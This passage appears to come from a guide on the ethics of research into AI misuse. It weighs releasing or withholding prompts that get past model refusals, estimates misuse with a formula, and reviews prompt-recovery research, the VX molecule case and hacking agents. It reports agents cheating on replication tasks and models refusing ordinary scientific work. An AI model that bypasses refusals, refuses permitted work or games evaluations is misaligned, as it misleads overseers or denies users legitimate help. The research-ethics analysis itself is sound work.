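5. Weigh that harm against the benefits, decide what to do and record the reason.
6. Repeat the analysis when the design or the results change.

Suppose the carrot team plans a second study, this time with a claim that could injure someone, such as that people with diabetes can replace their insulin with carrot juice. The team asks four models for 100 articles each. Three models comply with a plain request. The fourth refuses until the team finds a prompt that works. Two students rate the articles, some of which contain invented quotations from real doctors.

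| Who | Possible gain | Possible harm | Mitigation | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | Models that refuse more reliably; better detectors | Someone believes an article and stops taking insulin | Share the articles only with approved researchers, with a warning on each | Misusers can get similar articles from the three compliant models |
| Doctors in the invented quotations | Very little | False medical advice circulates under their names | Remove names and workplaces before sharing | Other details may still identify them |
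| The two raters | Pay and experience | Hours of reading dangerous advice are upsetting | Warn them, keep sessions short and pay them even if they stop | Some distress |
| Model developers | They learn how refusals fail | Bad publicity, and misuse before they can respond | Tell them before publication | They may not fix the problem |
| Other researchers | Texts for reanalysis and for building detectors | They can't fully replicate the study | Let an outside researcher test the withheld prompt | They have to trust that person's findings |
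| Misusers | A working prompt or finished articles | None that the team needs to prevent | Withhold the prompt that defeats refusals | The paper still tells them which models comply |
| The research team | A publication | Accusations of spreading medical falsehoods | Explain the purpose and label every example | Some people will only see a screenshot |

The team might publish its plain prompts, since anyone could think of them, and withhold the one that gets past the fourth model's refusals. It would share the edited articles on request. This is more precise than withholding all the prompts, and it lets outsiders repeat three quarters of the experiment.

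The table also helps with questions about the study's design. The team could avoid most of the danger by using dummy data, as the Commission suggests, and going back to carrots that glow in the dark. But a model that refuses to give deadly medical advice might still write about glowing carrots, so the safer study wouldn't answer the team's question. The team has to decide whether the answer is worth the remaining harm.

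The table doesn't show how likely or how large each harm is. The people filling it in also want to publish, and Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish and win grants can conflict with ethics. An outsider should therefore read the table, preferably someone willing to object if, for example, the entry for people with diabetes looks too optimistic.

### Recognising a risk and acting on it

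Researchers often name the danger of misuse but go no further. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited papers on autonomous hacking agents, which use language models to find and exploit weaknesses in computers. Researchers usually present these agents as tools for penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission. Anyone who obtains an agent can also use it to attack a system without that permission.

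The audit covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 35 came from a database search that produced 215 candidates, and 19 came from another 186 candidates that cited two early and influential studies. Happe and Cito scored each paper on eleven aspects of ethics, which they drew mostly from the Menlo principles and the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Happe coded the papers first, two language models coded them again, and both authors reviewed the disagreements.

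Thirty-one papers (57%) recognised dual use, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete mitigation. A concrete mitigation meant reporting a vulnerability or a bypassed refusal, restricting access for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to language-model attackers. Far more papers (91%) described safeguards that protect the laboratory from the agent during the experiment, such as running it in an isolated environment. These safeguards don't protect the public once someone else has the code.

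Half of the papers released something an attacker could use directly: 39% published their code, and another 11% printed offensive prompts without the full code. Only four papers (7%) reported withholding code or restricting access for security reasons. The remaining 43% did not mention availability.

Happe and Cito combine the four papers with the silent ones into a group of 27 that withheld material. The only concrete countermeasure they found in that group was the withholding itself. This finding rests on just four papers, but it is still a useful warning. Even counting generic advice, such as keeping systems up to date, only 26% of the group offered any countermeasure, compared with 41% of the papers that released code or prompts. A team that withholds its prompts can easily feel that it has dealt with misuse and do nothing else to protect the people at risk.

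The audit also suggests that such work rarely reaches an ethics board. None of the 54 papers reported a full board review. One mentioned a screening that found a full review unnecessary, and nine others seemed to involve people or outside systems but did not mention a review. Happe and Cito judged that the question of review did not apply to the other 44, even though a stranger could use the agents to do harm.

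These figures describe only what was written down, and Happe and Cito say they aren't judging conduct. A team may have warned a developer by email, or kept its code private to prevent misuse, without mentioning it. In their most generous calculation, the auditors treat silence about code as deliberate withholding, accept generic advice as a countermeasure, and assume that anyone who secured a laboratory recognised the danger. 52 papers then count as recognising the risk and 38 as acting on it, so the ratio falls from about four to one to less than one and a half to one.

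Interviews give some idea of what the papers leave out. Sri Ramulu and colleagues spoke to 24 security researchers for an average of 48 minutes each. Most described ethics as balancing harm against benefit, and found the balance hard to judge. They often relied on instinct and experience. Most had no formal training in ethics, and many had learned from supervisors or colleagues. They usually made difficult decisions with other people, and several had abandoned ideas because they could not find an acceptable way to carry them out.

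Very little of this appears in print. The same researchers examined 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839 of them, although many of those were theoretical. Only 159 discussed balancing or reducing risks. Papers probably understate how much researchers think about ethics, but the interviews probably overstate it, because people who agree to an interview about ethics are likely to care about it more than most and may describe their own behaviour favourably.

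Instinct is a particularly poor guide to third-party misuse because researchers will probably never hear about it if their prompt helps a stranger write propaganda, whereas they usually find out when they upset a volunteer and can do better next time.

### What to put before the board

A board can assess only what the researchers show it. One interviewee had seen authors give their board as little information as possible to get an easy approval. Before generating any text, a team that wants a real opinion on misuse should give the board full information. The team should return once it knows which prompts work.

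The submission should begin with a list of the study's prompts, outputs, annotations and code, stating what each set contains, who has a copy and what will happen to it. Material that carries different risks needs separate entries. In the carrot-juice study, a single entry for "prompts" would not show that only one prompt defeats a model's refusals.

The team should then describe at least two ways of releasing the material that it would be willing to carry out. For example, it might withhold the risky prompt from everyone, or give it only to approved researchers. For each option, the board needs to know who could check the results and what a misuser would gain. If the team offers only one plan, the board can approve or reject it but has nothing to compare it with.

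Raters deserve their own section, even if the board decides that they aren't human subjects. Researchers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues about psychological harm from working on subjects such as child abuse and violence between partners. Disinformation is usually milder, but reading hundreds of articles that urge people to stop taking their medicine is still unpleasant. The Common Rule's consent requirements are a sensible starting point. They include telling people about foreseeable discomfort and letting them leave without a penalty. The plan should also cover the researchers, who will probably read more of the texts than anyone.

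The team should explain how it will find and remove personal data in the outputs. Bailey and colleagues recommend asking whether anonymisation is the only protection, and whether someone could identify people by combining the data with other sources. The team should address invented statements separately, because a privacy check could miss them. For example, a false quotation attributed to a real doctor may contain no private information but could still damage the doctor's reputation.

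Finally, the submission should name the person who will decide about release after the board's review ends. That person will have to act if a developer fixes the flaw, a researcher asks for the withheld prompt or an article leaks. A good standard is the Commission's requirement that ethics advisors be independent, free of conflicts of interest and from outside both the project and its host institution. An outsider will know less about the study, though, and a small team may not find one who qualifies. In that case, a senior colleague who isn't an author is a reasonable compromise.

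If the board replies that misuse is outside its remit, the team can take the same documents to the university's officials or an outside advisor. Many of the interviewees wanted a body to advise the whole security research community while studies were still being designed, but nobody knew who would staff it or pay for it.

Whatever the answer, the team should ask the board for a written statement of what it considered and repeat that statement in the paper. "The board reviewed the raters' consent and did not assess the release of the prompts" is more useful to readers than "the board approved this study", even if it is less impressive.

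## Estimating what prompts and outputs would give a misuser

The stakeholder table for the carrot-juice study lists a working prompt among the things a misuser could gain. Before deciding whether to withhold the prompt, the team needs to estimate how many people would use it and how many of them could manage without it. Even a rough estimate can indicate whether withholding it would prevent much harm.

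### The offence-defence balance of a publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out what such an estimate should include. In international relations, the offence-defence balance is the ease of attacking compared with the ease of defending. Shevlane and Dafoe used the idea to ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge would help attackers or defenders more. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out benefits of open science unrelated to security, such as economic growth. A team could therefore find that publication would increase misuse and still have good reasons to publish.

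Shevlane and Dafoe start with what attackers would know if the researchers published nothing. Some attackers could discover the results themselves, and others could learn them from fellow attackers. Researchers often argue that another team will soon publish the same result anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and suggest that researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten teams find similar prompts and each publishes because the other nine probably will, all ten prompts become public, even if every team would have preferred that none were published.

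To misuse a paper, attackers must also find it and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or knowledge that it doesn't supply. A prompt requires very little else, because anyone can paste it into a chat window. Attackers can also misuse some defensive work, for example by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". An experienced propagandist could probably write a prompt as good as the carrot-juice team's, but a less skilled one who follows AI research could not, and would gain a lot from copying theirs. The zone differs for each artefact. Generation code, for example, mainly helps people with modest skills, since experts can rebuild it from the paper.

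Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to apply it. A publication can help by alerting them to a danger, but only if they hadn't already noticed it. Developers have known for years that their models can write disinformation, so another general warning adds little, but they might learn something from a prompt that defeats a new model's refusals. The benefit then depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. All of this matters more when a successful attack would do more harm.

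### Why software flaws are an unreliable guide

Much of the argument for publishing AI research openly comes from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing flaws works there because defenders can repair software quickly and cheaply. They contrast it with fields where publication helps defenders less.

| Published knowledge | Available defence | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often ready within weeks | The maker, who can often update users' copies automatically |
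| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replacing the lock system | The owner of every building with master keys |
| A method of enriching uranium | No adequate defence against a nuclear bomb | Nobody can solve the problem |
| A method of imitating someone's voice | No longer trusting a familiar voice | Everyone who uses a telephone |

Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits social habits like this because AI imitates things that only people used to do. Warning the public about machine-written text has a similar drawback, because readers who take the warning seriously may start to distrust true articles too.

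Automatic detection doesn't fully solve the problem. When the makers of the fake-news model Grover used a detector to filter its articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. A working detector may also be impractical to use. To catch an imitated voice, a telephone company might have to monitor everyone's calls and put up with false alarms about ordinary conversations.

A misuse study resembles both the software flaw and the imitated voice. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the model and protect every user at once. Nobody can repair the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and no update stops a reader from believing a well-written false article. The comparison with software therefore fits a prompt that defeats one company's refusals better than it fits AI research in general, but it stops applying when the misuser switches to another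 model.

Shevlane and Dafoe also suspect that large technology companies, which often have to provide the defence, would discover many weaknesses without help. This is less convincing for misuse studies, since outsiders do them partly to find failures that the developer missed. Overall, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They measured none of the factors, so their framework lists what a team should estimate but includes no estimates.

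### Obscurity and the ten-dollar argument

In 2023, Vykopal and colleagues made the best case for releasing everything. They combined the motto against security through obscurity, the public's right to know, and the low cost of generating the articles again.

The motto is good advice for developers, who shouldn't assume that nobody will ever find a prompt that defeats their model's refusals. Researchers who have found one have to ask how many people would misuse it if they published it. The chance that misusers will find the prompt themselves is no reason to publish it. An advocate of openness could reply that publication would get the flaw fixed. That may be true if the developer has ignored a private report, but it assumes that the flaw can be fixed.

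The public's right to know is a good reason to publish the finding. People don't need the prompt to learn that a model writes medical disinformation, although without it they have to trust the researchers more.

The cost argument is the strongest of the three. Generating 1,200 articles with ChatGPT costs roughly $10, or less than a cent each. Refusals would hardly change the price, since human annotators found neither a refusal nor a disclaimer in 105 of the 120 ChatGPT texts. Anyone who wants articles like these can generate new ones about this week's news, which would probably be more useful than the researchers' old ones. This is convincing evidence that releasing the texts gave misusers very little.

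However, the estimate covers only the cost of generating text once someone has a working prompt. Vykopal and colleagues used ordinary requests, which take almost no effort to think of. Suppose the carrot-juice team spent three weeks finding a prompt that gets past the fourth model's refusals. Generating a thousand articles with it might still cost about $10, but a misuser who copied the prompt would also save three weeks' work.

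The limitations section of the 2023 paper gives some support to this distinction between generating text and finding a prompt. Vykopal and colleagues explain there that they tried only a few prompts, and that a focused attacker might write better ones and get around some safety measures. Good prompts would therefore be of some use to an attacker. But an attacker who can write better prompts than the researchers doesn't need theirs, so the same admission also supports open release.

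That reply works for skilled and patient attackers, who are outside the Goldilocks zone, but less well for people who would give up after a few refusals. A better reply, at least for disinformation, is that those people can use a more compliant model. Three of the four models in the carrot-juice study wrote the articles on request, so a prompt that gets the fourth to comply is useful to a misuser only if that model writes something the others can't.

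### A simple model of added misuse

A short formula makes it easier to see what these arguments disagree about:

added misuse = N × s × (1 − r)

The number of people who would misuse the prompt and could not have done so without its publication is N × s × (1 − r). Here N is the number of would-be misusers who read the paper, and s is the share of them who would act if they had the prompt. The last term, r, is the chance that a person in that share already has an equivalent prompt or can rebuild one from the paper and other sources.

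The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose 200 would-be misusers read the carrot-juice paper (N = 200) and 5% of them, or ten people, would act (s = 0.05). If r is 0.9, nine of the ten would manage without the prompt, so publishing it adds one case. If r is 0.3, three would manage without it, so publishing it adds seven.

A high r should not reassure a team, because most of the misuse would happen even if the team withheld the prompt. In both cases ten people misuse a model if the team publishes the prompt, but at r = 0.9, nine of them do so even if the team withholds it. A team that estimates a high r can expect withholding the prompt to achieve little, and may have to look at what else in the paper helps misusers.

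The formula counts every case equally, although one person might post a single article and another might flood a website with thousands. The people who would act may be more skilled than other readers, so r should describe them and not the average reader. N is the hardest number to guess because a prompt can spread without the paper. If someone copied it to a forum with 20,000 would-be misusers, the same 5% and an r of 0.3 would give 700 cases.

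The team must then compare the added misuse with the misuse that defenders would fail to prevent if the prompt were withheld. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 defensive teams read the paper and 10% of them would use the prompt to improve refusals or detectors. Each of those two teams would prevent four cases of misuse with the prompt, and has a 50% chance of preventing the same cases without it. Withholding the prompt would then lead to 20 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 4 cases, on average, that defenders would otherwise have prevented.

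| r for misusers | Cases even if the team withholds the prompt | Cases added by publishing it | Cases that defenders prevent only if it is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

With these figures, the team should publish the prompt if r is above 0.6 and withhold it if r is lower. Giving the prompt privately to some defenders would reduce their loss and strengthen the case for withholding it from publication.

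The table holds the defenders' chances fixed while the misusers' chances vary, which is unrealistic. Anything that helps misusers rebuild a prompt, such as a detailed description of it, would probably help defenders too. If both groups were equally able to rebuild it, a higher r would shrink the benefit and the harm of publishing by the same proportion, so the better choice would stay the same but matter less. Withholding is most justified when defenders can easily do without the prompt and misusers can't.

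None of this makes the invented numbers more accurate. The formula is useful mainly because people using it have to say what they disagree about. Someone who thinks the prompt is obvious is claiming that r is high, and someone who thinks nobody would bother is claiming that s is low. The team can test the first claim to some extent, but it is much less likely to find out how many people with bad intentions will read its paper.

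### How much readers can rebuild from the paper

A misuser may already have an equivalent prompt because other researchers have published one or because another model doesn't refuse. Otherwise, the paper itself is often the best guide to writing one. If its methods section names the technique and explains how the prompt is organised, the reader may only have to work out the wording. Methods sections are meant to let others repeat the work, so a good one also makes a withheld prompt easier to reconstruct.

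Small omissions can still make an exact replication impossible. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* with AI agents, which are language models that can carry out long tasks using software. Eleven of the papers were ambiguous in at least one place about how to carry out the analysis. More detail helps, though not always by much. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), agents' success at reproducing results rose from 57.4% to 64.4% when they received a fuller research package, including code, complete specifications and a record of failed attempts.

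A misuser can use any prompt that works, but a researcher who wants to check a refusal rate needs the original prompt or something very close to it. Withholding details of a prompt can therefore stop an honest replication while hardly delaying misuse.

Agents may also do the rebuilding for people who lack the skill. No study described here tested agents on misuse papers, but several tested them on other research in 2026, and their results differed widely.

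In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data from 48 social-science papers and a description of the methods, but not the code, the results or the papers themselves. The three best agents got the direction of an effect right about 85–91% of the time. The best one came within the original study's normal margin of error for more than 80% of the estimates. The researchers traced most of the mistakes to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers, and fewer to the agents.

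Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, report an even higher success rate. They gave agents four papers without the original code and told them to treat each missing detail as a hypothesis to test and record. In 12 runs, the agents matched all 158 results they set out to reproduce, but they chose those results themselves and decided how close a match had to be, subject to automatic checks. Three of the papers also present widely used methods from 2016 and 2017, so the models' training data probably included similar code.

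Agents do much worse when the research depends on specialised scientific software. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. The best of ten agents, GPT-6-Astra, earned an average of 59% of the available marks but fully reproduced only 14% of the results. In 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent fully reproduced the results. The agents were fairly good at setting up and running an experiment, but much weaker at producing evidence that supported the original claim.

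Recent language-model papers may be particularly hard for AI agents to replicate. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed individual results figures from 100 papers and asked agents to recreate each figure within an hour, using part of a single processor. Every agent did worse on newer papers, and the ordinary coding agents did worst on papers about language technology. The researchers suspect that newer work is harder because models' training data contains less about it and because the experiments require more computing power.

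Rebuilding a withheld prompt would involve little of this difficulty. It requires no simulation and hardly any computing power, and the misuser knows within seconds whether an attempt has failed. The misuser also does not need evidence that would satisfy a scientist. An agent is therefore probably more likely to find a working substitute for a prompt than to reproduce an antenna design.

The main obstacle is that the agent might refuse to help. In *PAPERBENCHX*, two Anthropic models refused 12% and 14% of the tasks, even though the tasks were ordinary scientific work. They would presumably refuse a request to rebuild a disinformation prompt more often. The other eight agents refused none. This doesn't prove that they would help with a harmful task, but a misuser whose first agent refuses can try many others.

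### Recovering prompts from outputs

A team that releases its outputs but withholds its prompts assumes that nobody can recover the prompts from the outputs. Research on such recovery, called language-model inversion, suggests that this assumption is mostly safe for the prompts' exact wording.

The most successful methods for recovering prompts use the model's token probabilities, which published texts don't contain. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) reports recovering 27% of prompts exactly from these probabilities for one small model, Llama 2 7B. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from several steps in a row and in one case raised exact recovery from 17% to 60%. A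 team that has saved the probabilities should therefore leave them out of the dataset unless a researcher needs them.

Recovering a prompt from the text alone is much harder. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, trained a program to turn an output into a form that the original model can process, then had the model guess the prompt. They tested this method on eight collections of ordinary requests and one of system prompts, the longer, standing instructions that developers write for a chatbot. It exactly recovered 10.43% of the ordinary requests from a single output each, but only 0.40% of the system prompts from eight outputs each.

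The meaning was easier to recover. GPT-4o, as the judge, rated the guesses at about 74% for the ordinary requests and 94% for the system prompts. The method generally did worse on longer prompts and on requests unlike those in its training data. It also needs the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This requirement would rule out GPT-4o in the personalized disinformation study, but not the five downloadable models.

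A less precise approach doesn't require model weights. Ye and colleagues also showed GPT-4o four examples of outputs with their prompts, then asked it to guess the prompts behind other outputs. It recovered only about 4% of the ordinary requests exactly, but its guesses scored 65% for similarity in meaning. Anyone with access to a good chatbot could try this on a released dataset.

Working out a prompt's meaning from its output may not help a misuser much. Anyone who reads an article claiming that carrot juice replaces insulin can tell that the prompt asked for such an article. The useful part of the prompt is whatever stopped the model from refusing, and this may leave no trace in the output. Different prompts can also produce the same output, as in Ye and colleagues' example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce 2.

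*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) states that no existing method reliably recovers a prompt from the output text alone or from the model's raw scores alone. The paper's own method uses the raw scores and can recover natural text of up to 17 tokens, about the length of a short sentence. A prompt that contains a false story and describes its intended readers is longer than that.

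Releasing ordinary text therefore raises r only slightly in most cases. The exception is an output that repeats or comments on its instructions, as chatbots often do before starting an article. The team should search for such passages before sharing the dataset, because they could reveal the prompt even to someone who doesn't know about inversion.

### Testing whether an outsider can rebuild the prompt

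The team can estimate r directly by giving outsiders the paper without the prompts and asking them to reproduce its result. The designs of the agent studies suggest how to make this test fair.

1. **Prepare the material.** Use the paper exactly as the team plans to publish it, with any outputs that will be available to the public.
2. **Choose the outsiders.** They should never have seen the prompts, and their skills should resemble those of the misusers that worry the team most. An expert on getting around refusals would succeed too easily. AI agents can take part as well, and the team can run them many times.
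3. **Divide them into two groups.** One group gets the whole redacted paper and the other gets only the abstract. Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether the paper helped or the outsiders would have succeeded anyway.
4. **Define success in advance.** For example, an outsider succeeds if the fourth model complies with at least 80% as many requests as it did with the team's own prompt. The requests should include false claims that the outsider hasn't seen.
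5. **Set a limit.** Give everyone the same number of hours and the same budget.
6. **Prevent cheating.** The outsiders must not look for the prompts online or ask the authors.
7. **Check the results.** The team should run each outsider's prompt again from the beginning and count only the new outputs.

Kohler and colleagues found that, in early versions of their experiment, agents with access to the published results often cheated by copying them. They later gave each agent a separate workspace, scanned the files and web addresses it had opened, and had another model review each run. They inspected suspicious runs by hand. The final check in the list follows *PAPERBENCHX*, whose evaluators deleted each agent's results and ran its submission again from scratch.

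The outsiders should also write down what they had to guess and which parts of the paper helped them. Their notes might show that one sentence in the methods section revealed the technique. The team could consider removing that sentence, though this would make the study harder to assess.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each group has ten people, and that eight succeed with the redacted paper and three with only the abstract. For people of this skill, r is about 0.8 if the team publishes the paper as planned. In the earlier example, with ten people ready to act, publishing the prompt would add only two cases, but the redacted paper would already have led to five more than the abstract alone. The team would therefore prevent more cases by shortening the methods section than by withholding the prompt, if it were willing to publish such a vague paper.

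Ten people are too few for a precise answer. If eight of ten succeed, the true rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97%, so publishing the prompt might add less than one case or more than five. A one-sided result is more informative. If nearly everyone succeeds within an hour, the team has little reason to keep the prompt secret.

Failure is harder to interpret because volunteers may stop after the two hours they agreed to, while a misuser can keep trying for a month. Better agents may also succeed next year where the current ones fail, so the estimate will go out of date. The test also creates a risk, because every outsider who succeeds has written another working prompt. The team must protect those prompts as carefully as its own and agree with the outsiders on what will happen to the prompts afterward.

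### When the outputs are the dangerous part

So far, the outputs have seemed much less useful to a misuser than a prompt that took skill to find. The obvious risk with false news articles is that someone will remove the warning label and post the text. Few people would probably bother, since they can generate a new article for less than a cent. Someone could also train a model on a large enough collection of outputs to make it produce similar text more readily.

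Reuse can also happen by accident. Vykopal and colleagues found that models invented names, events and statistics to support the false stories. A reader who finds one of these inventions in a public dataset, or in an extract without its label, may believe it and repeat it. Labelling each article helps more than labelling the whole dataset, because people are more likely to copy a single article than all 1,200.

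In some fields, the outputs are more dangerous than the instructions that produced them. The best-known example is from chemistry and involved a program that designs molecules, not a language model. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about possible misuse of AI in drug discovery. The company's software normally avoids toxic molecules, but its researchers changed it to favor them and ran it.

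In less than six hours, the software designed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. It predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than known weapons. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers felt they might already have crossed an ethical line. They decided not to narrow the list or test any of the molecules.

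Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues described the experiment in a 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They explained the basic idea but left out details of the method, which they let the peer reviewers see. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* includes the quotation that the results were kept "under lock and key". Ekins adds in later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that a Swiss government laboratory approved the text before submission. The editor and reviewers then cut further details that the authors had thought safe.

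This is nearly the opposite of releasing disinformation articles and withholding the prompts. The authors published the idea of rewarding toxicity, which fits in one sentence, but a list of 40,000 molecules might contain a weapon that nobody has thought of.

Experts disagreed about how much the list would have helped anyone. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the fear unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. In the formula, r is high because a misuser can choose a known poison. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory failed in practice. This is an argument that s is low, because few readers of a list could make the molecules on it. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly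 could still speed up the development of a weapon.

The list could be unsafe to publish even if von Csefalvay and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are both right. An estimate of 0.01 added cases would be negligible for a false article about carrots but alarming for a nerve agent. The formula gives only the number of added cases, so a team in a field like the latter also needs to multiply the result by the harm one case could do. When that harm is very large, even a small mistake in r or s could change the decision.

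Ekins later questioned whether the commentary should have been published, although it led to briefings and talks with governments and scientists around the world. His recommendations include weighing the risks and benefits before starting, and asking whether anyone should do the work. If a study's outputs could themselves be dangerous, the right time to estimate their value to a misuser is before the study begins, because once the outputs exist, someone has to keep them secure.

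## Keeping the results checkable when prompts are withheld

Withholding prompts to prevent misuse also keeps them from readers who want to check the results. How much this matters depends on what they want to check. Anyone who obtains PerDisNews, the 2,268 articles from the personalized disinformation study, can recount the refusals, but they can't determine from the articles why refusals became rarer as the requests became more personalized.

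### What the articles can settle

PerDisNews should contain three articles for every combination of model, false story, target group and level of personalization. If each article is labeled with its combination, an outsider can check this quickly. A gap might mean that someone removed an inconvenient result. A complete set makes this less likely, but the team could still have generated other articles and discarded them.

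The outsider could then recount the refusals. Zugecova and colleagues used a phrase search and a language model to detect them. Their results differed most for Falcon, and the outsider could settle the difference by reading its 378 texts. The two methods differed much more on "noise", meaning stray code and unfilled placeholders that would not appear in a newspaper. The search found noise in 42% of Mistral Nemo's texts, while the language model found it in 10%.

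Outsiders can also score the articles' personalization again, using a newer model that wrote none of them to avoid the risk of a model favouring its own work. More human raters would help too, because the five authors who scored a sample all agreed in only a third of cases, although at least three agreed in 90%.

An outsider could rerun the test with other detectors to see how far the result depends on the choice of program. The average detection rate fell by about three percentage points as personalization increased. Detection-Longformer fell from 89.7% to 83.3% and Binoculars from 83.3% to 80.3%, while the best detector's rate didn't change. About two thirds of the decline comes from Detection-Longformer. An outsider could also remove the refusals before running the detectors. The authors found refusals slightly harder to detect, and the least personalized articles include the most of them,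 so removing them should make the decline a little larger.

| Claim | What an outsider can do with the articles | What the prompts would add |
|---|---|---|
| Most models comply | Recount the refusals | Whether the requests were plain or used a trick |
| The articles suit their readers | Score them again with new raters | How much of the tailoring the request dictated |
| Personalized articles are harder to detect | Run the same detectors and others | Whether the request also changed the writing style |
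| Personalization makes refusals less likely | Confirm that refusals fell | Whether the requests differed in any other way |
| Newer models refuse more often | Nothing | The same requests to send to newer models |

### Reworking the refusal figures

Readers can check some results without the articles. For example, Zugecova and colleagues report refusal figures for the three levels of personalization. These are probably shares of the whole dataset, and a reader can test this against other figures in the paper.

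| Request | Reported figure | Refusals, if it is a share of all 2,268 texts | Rate among the 756 texts at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group | 5.2% | About 118 | 15.6% |
| Named group | 4.5% | About 102 | 13.5% |
| Described group | 3.5% | About 79 | 10.5% |

The three reported figures appear to be shares of the whole dataset, since they add up to the overall refusal rate. If they were rates within each level, the dataset would contain only about 100 refusals, but Gemma alone refused 66% of its 378 requests, or about 249. Excluding refusals also reduces the paper's count of articles that argue against the false story from 266 to 20, so there must have been at least 246 refusals. This is an inference, but the numbers would be hard to explain otherwise.

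The same kind of arithmetic shows how much the result depends on Gemma. The paper reports 152 refusals by Gemma "out of 378", which is 40% and doesn't match the 66%. However, the chart it describes covers only requests that named or described a group, and each model received 252 of those. On that reading, Gemma refused about 60% of personalized requests and about 77% of the others (97 of 126). The combined refusal rate for the other five models went from about 3.3% to 2.3%. Gemma's change is large enough to take seriously, but the change in the rest is tiny.

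Falcon may have refused personalized requests more often than non-personalized ones. It refused 19 of its 252 personalized requests (7.5%), which leaves between six and nine refusals among the other 126 (5–7%). The authors write that the fall in refusals was consistent for each model, but Falcon would be an exception, though only by a few texts. Anyone with the dataset could check this by counting the refusals.

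Gemma's 126 baseline texts also provide less evidence than 126 texts from different requests would. A request that mentions no group should be the same for students as for pensioners, so the texts probably came from only six requests, one for each false story, which the team sent 21 times each. An outsider could check the stories one by one, and a fall in all six would be much more convincing than a large fall in one.

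### Why refusals fell

Even a perfect recount would not show why refusals fell, because the models might have been responding to longer prompts rather than to personalization. Length is unlikely to explain the first drop, from about 118 refusals to 102, because naming a group should add only a few words. But that drop is only 16 texts. The larger drop, from 102 to 79, came when the team added a whole paragraph describing the group.

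To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could replace the description with an equally long paragraph about something irrelevant, such as a town's bus timetable. If refusals fell just as much, length would be the better explanation. The test requires generating new outputs, so the researcher would need the prompts or something close to them.

An outsider could replicate the experiment fairly closely, since little is missing apart from the wording of the request. The paper gives the group descriptions, story titles and generation settings, and the team took the stories' summaries from the public 2023 study by Vykopal and colleagues. If an outsider's own wording produced the same fall in refusals, the finding would be stronger than after an exact replication, because it wouldn't depend on one team's phrasing. A failure to find the same fall would be much harder to interpret.

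### The dispute over hacking agents

In 2024, a dispute arose over a study whose team had released neither its prompts nor its outputs. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI agents could attack software through publicly known flaws that many users had not yet fixed. They collected 15 such flaws and gave the agent up to five attempts at each, in isolated copies of the software. An agent based on GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the public description of the flaw, and one (7%) when it didn't. Nine other models exploited none.

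The team reported that its agent took 91 lines of code and used a 1,056-token prompt, which encouraged it to be creative and not give up. The team withheld the prompt but offered it on request. OpenAI had seen the findings before publication and asked the researchers not to release their prompts to the public.

The agent could also search the web, which the security researcher Chris Rohlf thought undermined the result. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he found public exploits (working attacks) for 11 of the 15 flaws. The US government's vulnerability database linked to each of them, and many were easy to find through Google, so the agent might have looked them up. The drop to 7% fits this explanation as well as the team's own, because an agent can use a description both to understand a flaw and to search for an exploit.

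Copying can't explain all of the agent's successes, though. Rohlf found no public exploit for four of the 15 flaws, and the agent failed on only two in total, so it must have exploited at least two without a public exploit that Rohlf could find. Those two successes would still be interesting, but they wouldn't support a headline figure of 87%.

The agent's logs could have settled the argument by showing which web pages it opened before each success. Releasing the prompt probably would not have. Fang and colleagues did not publish the logs either, although they said OpenAI's request concerned only the prompts. The logs would have contained attacks on real software, but for most of the flaws such attacks were already easy to find online. A second run with web search switched off would have been even better evidence.

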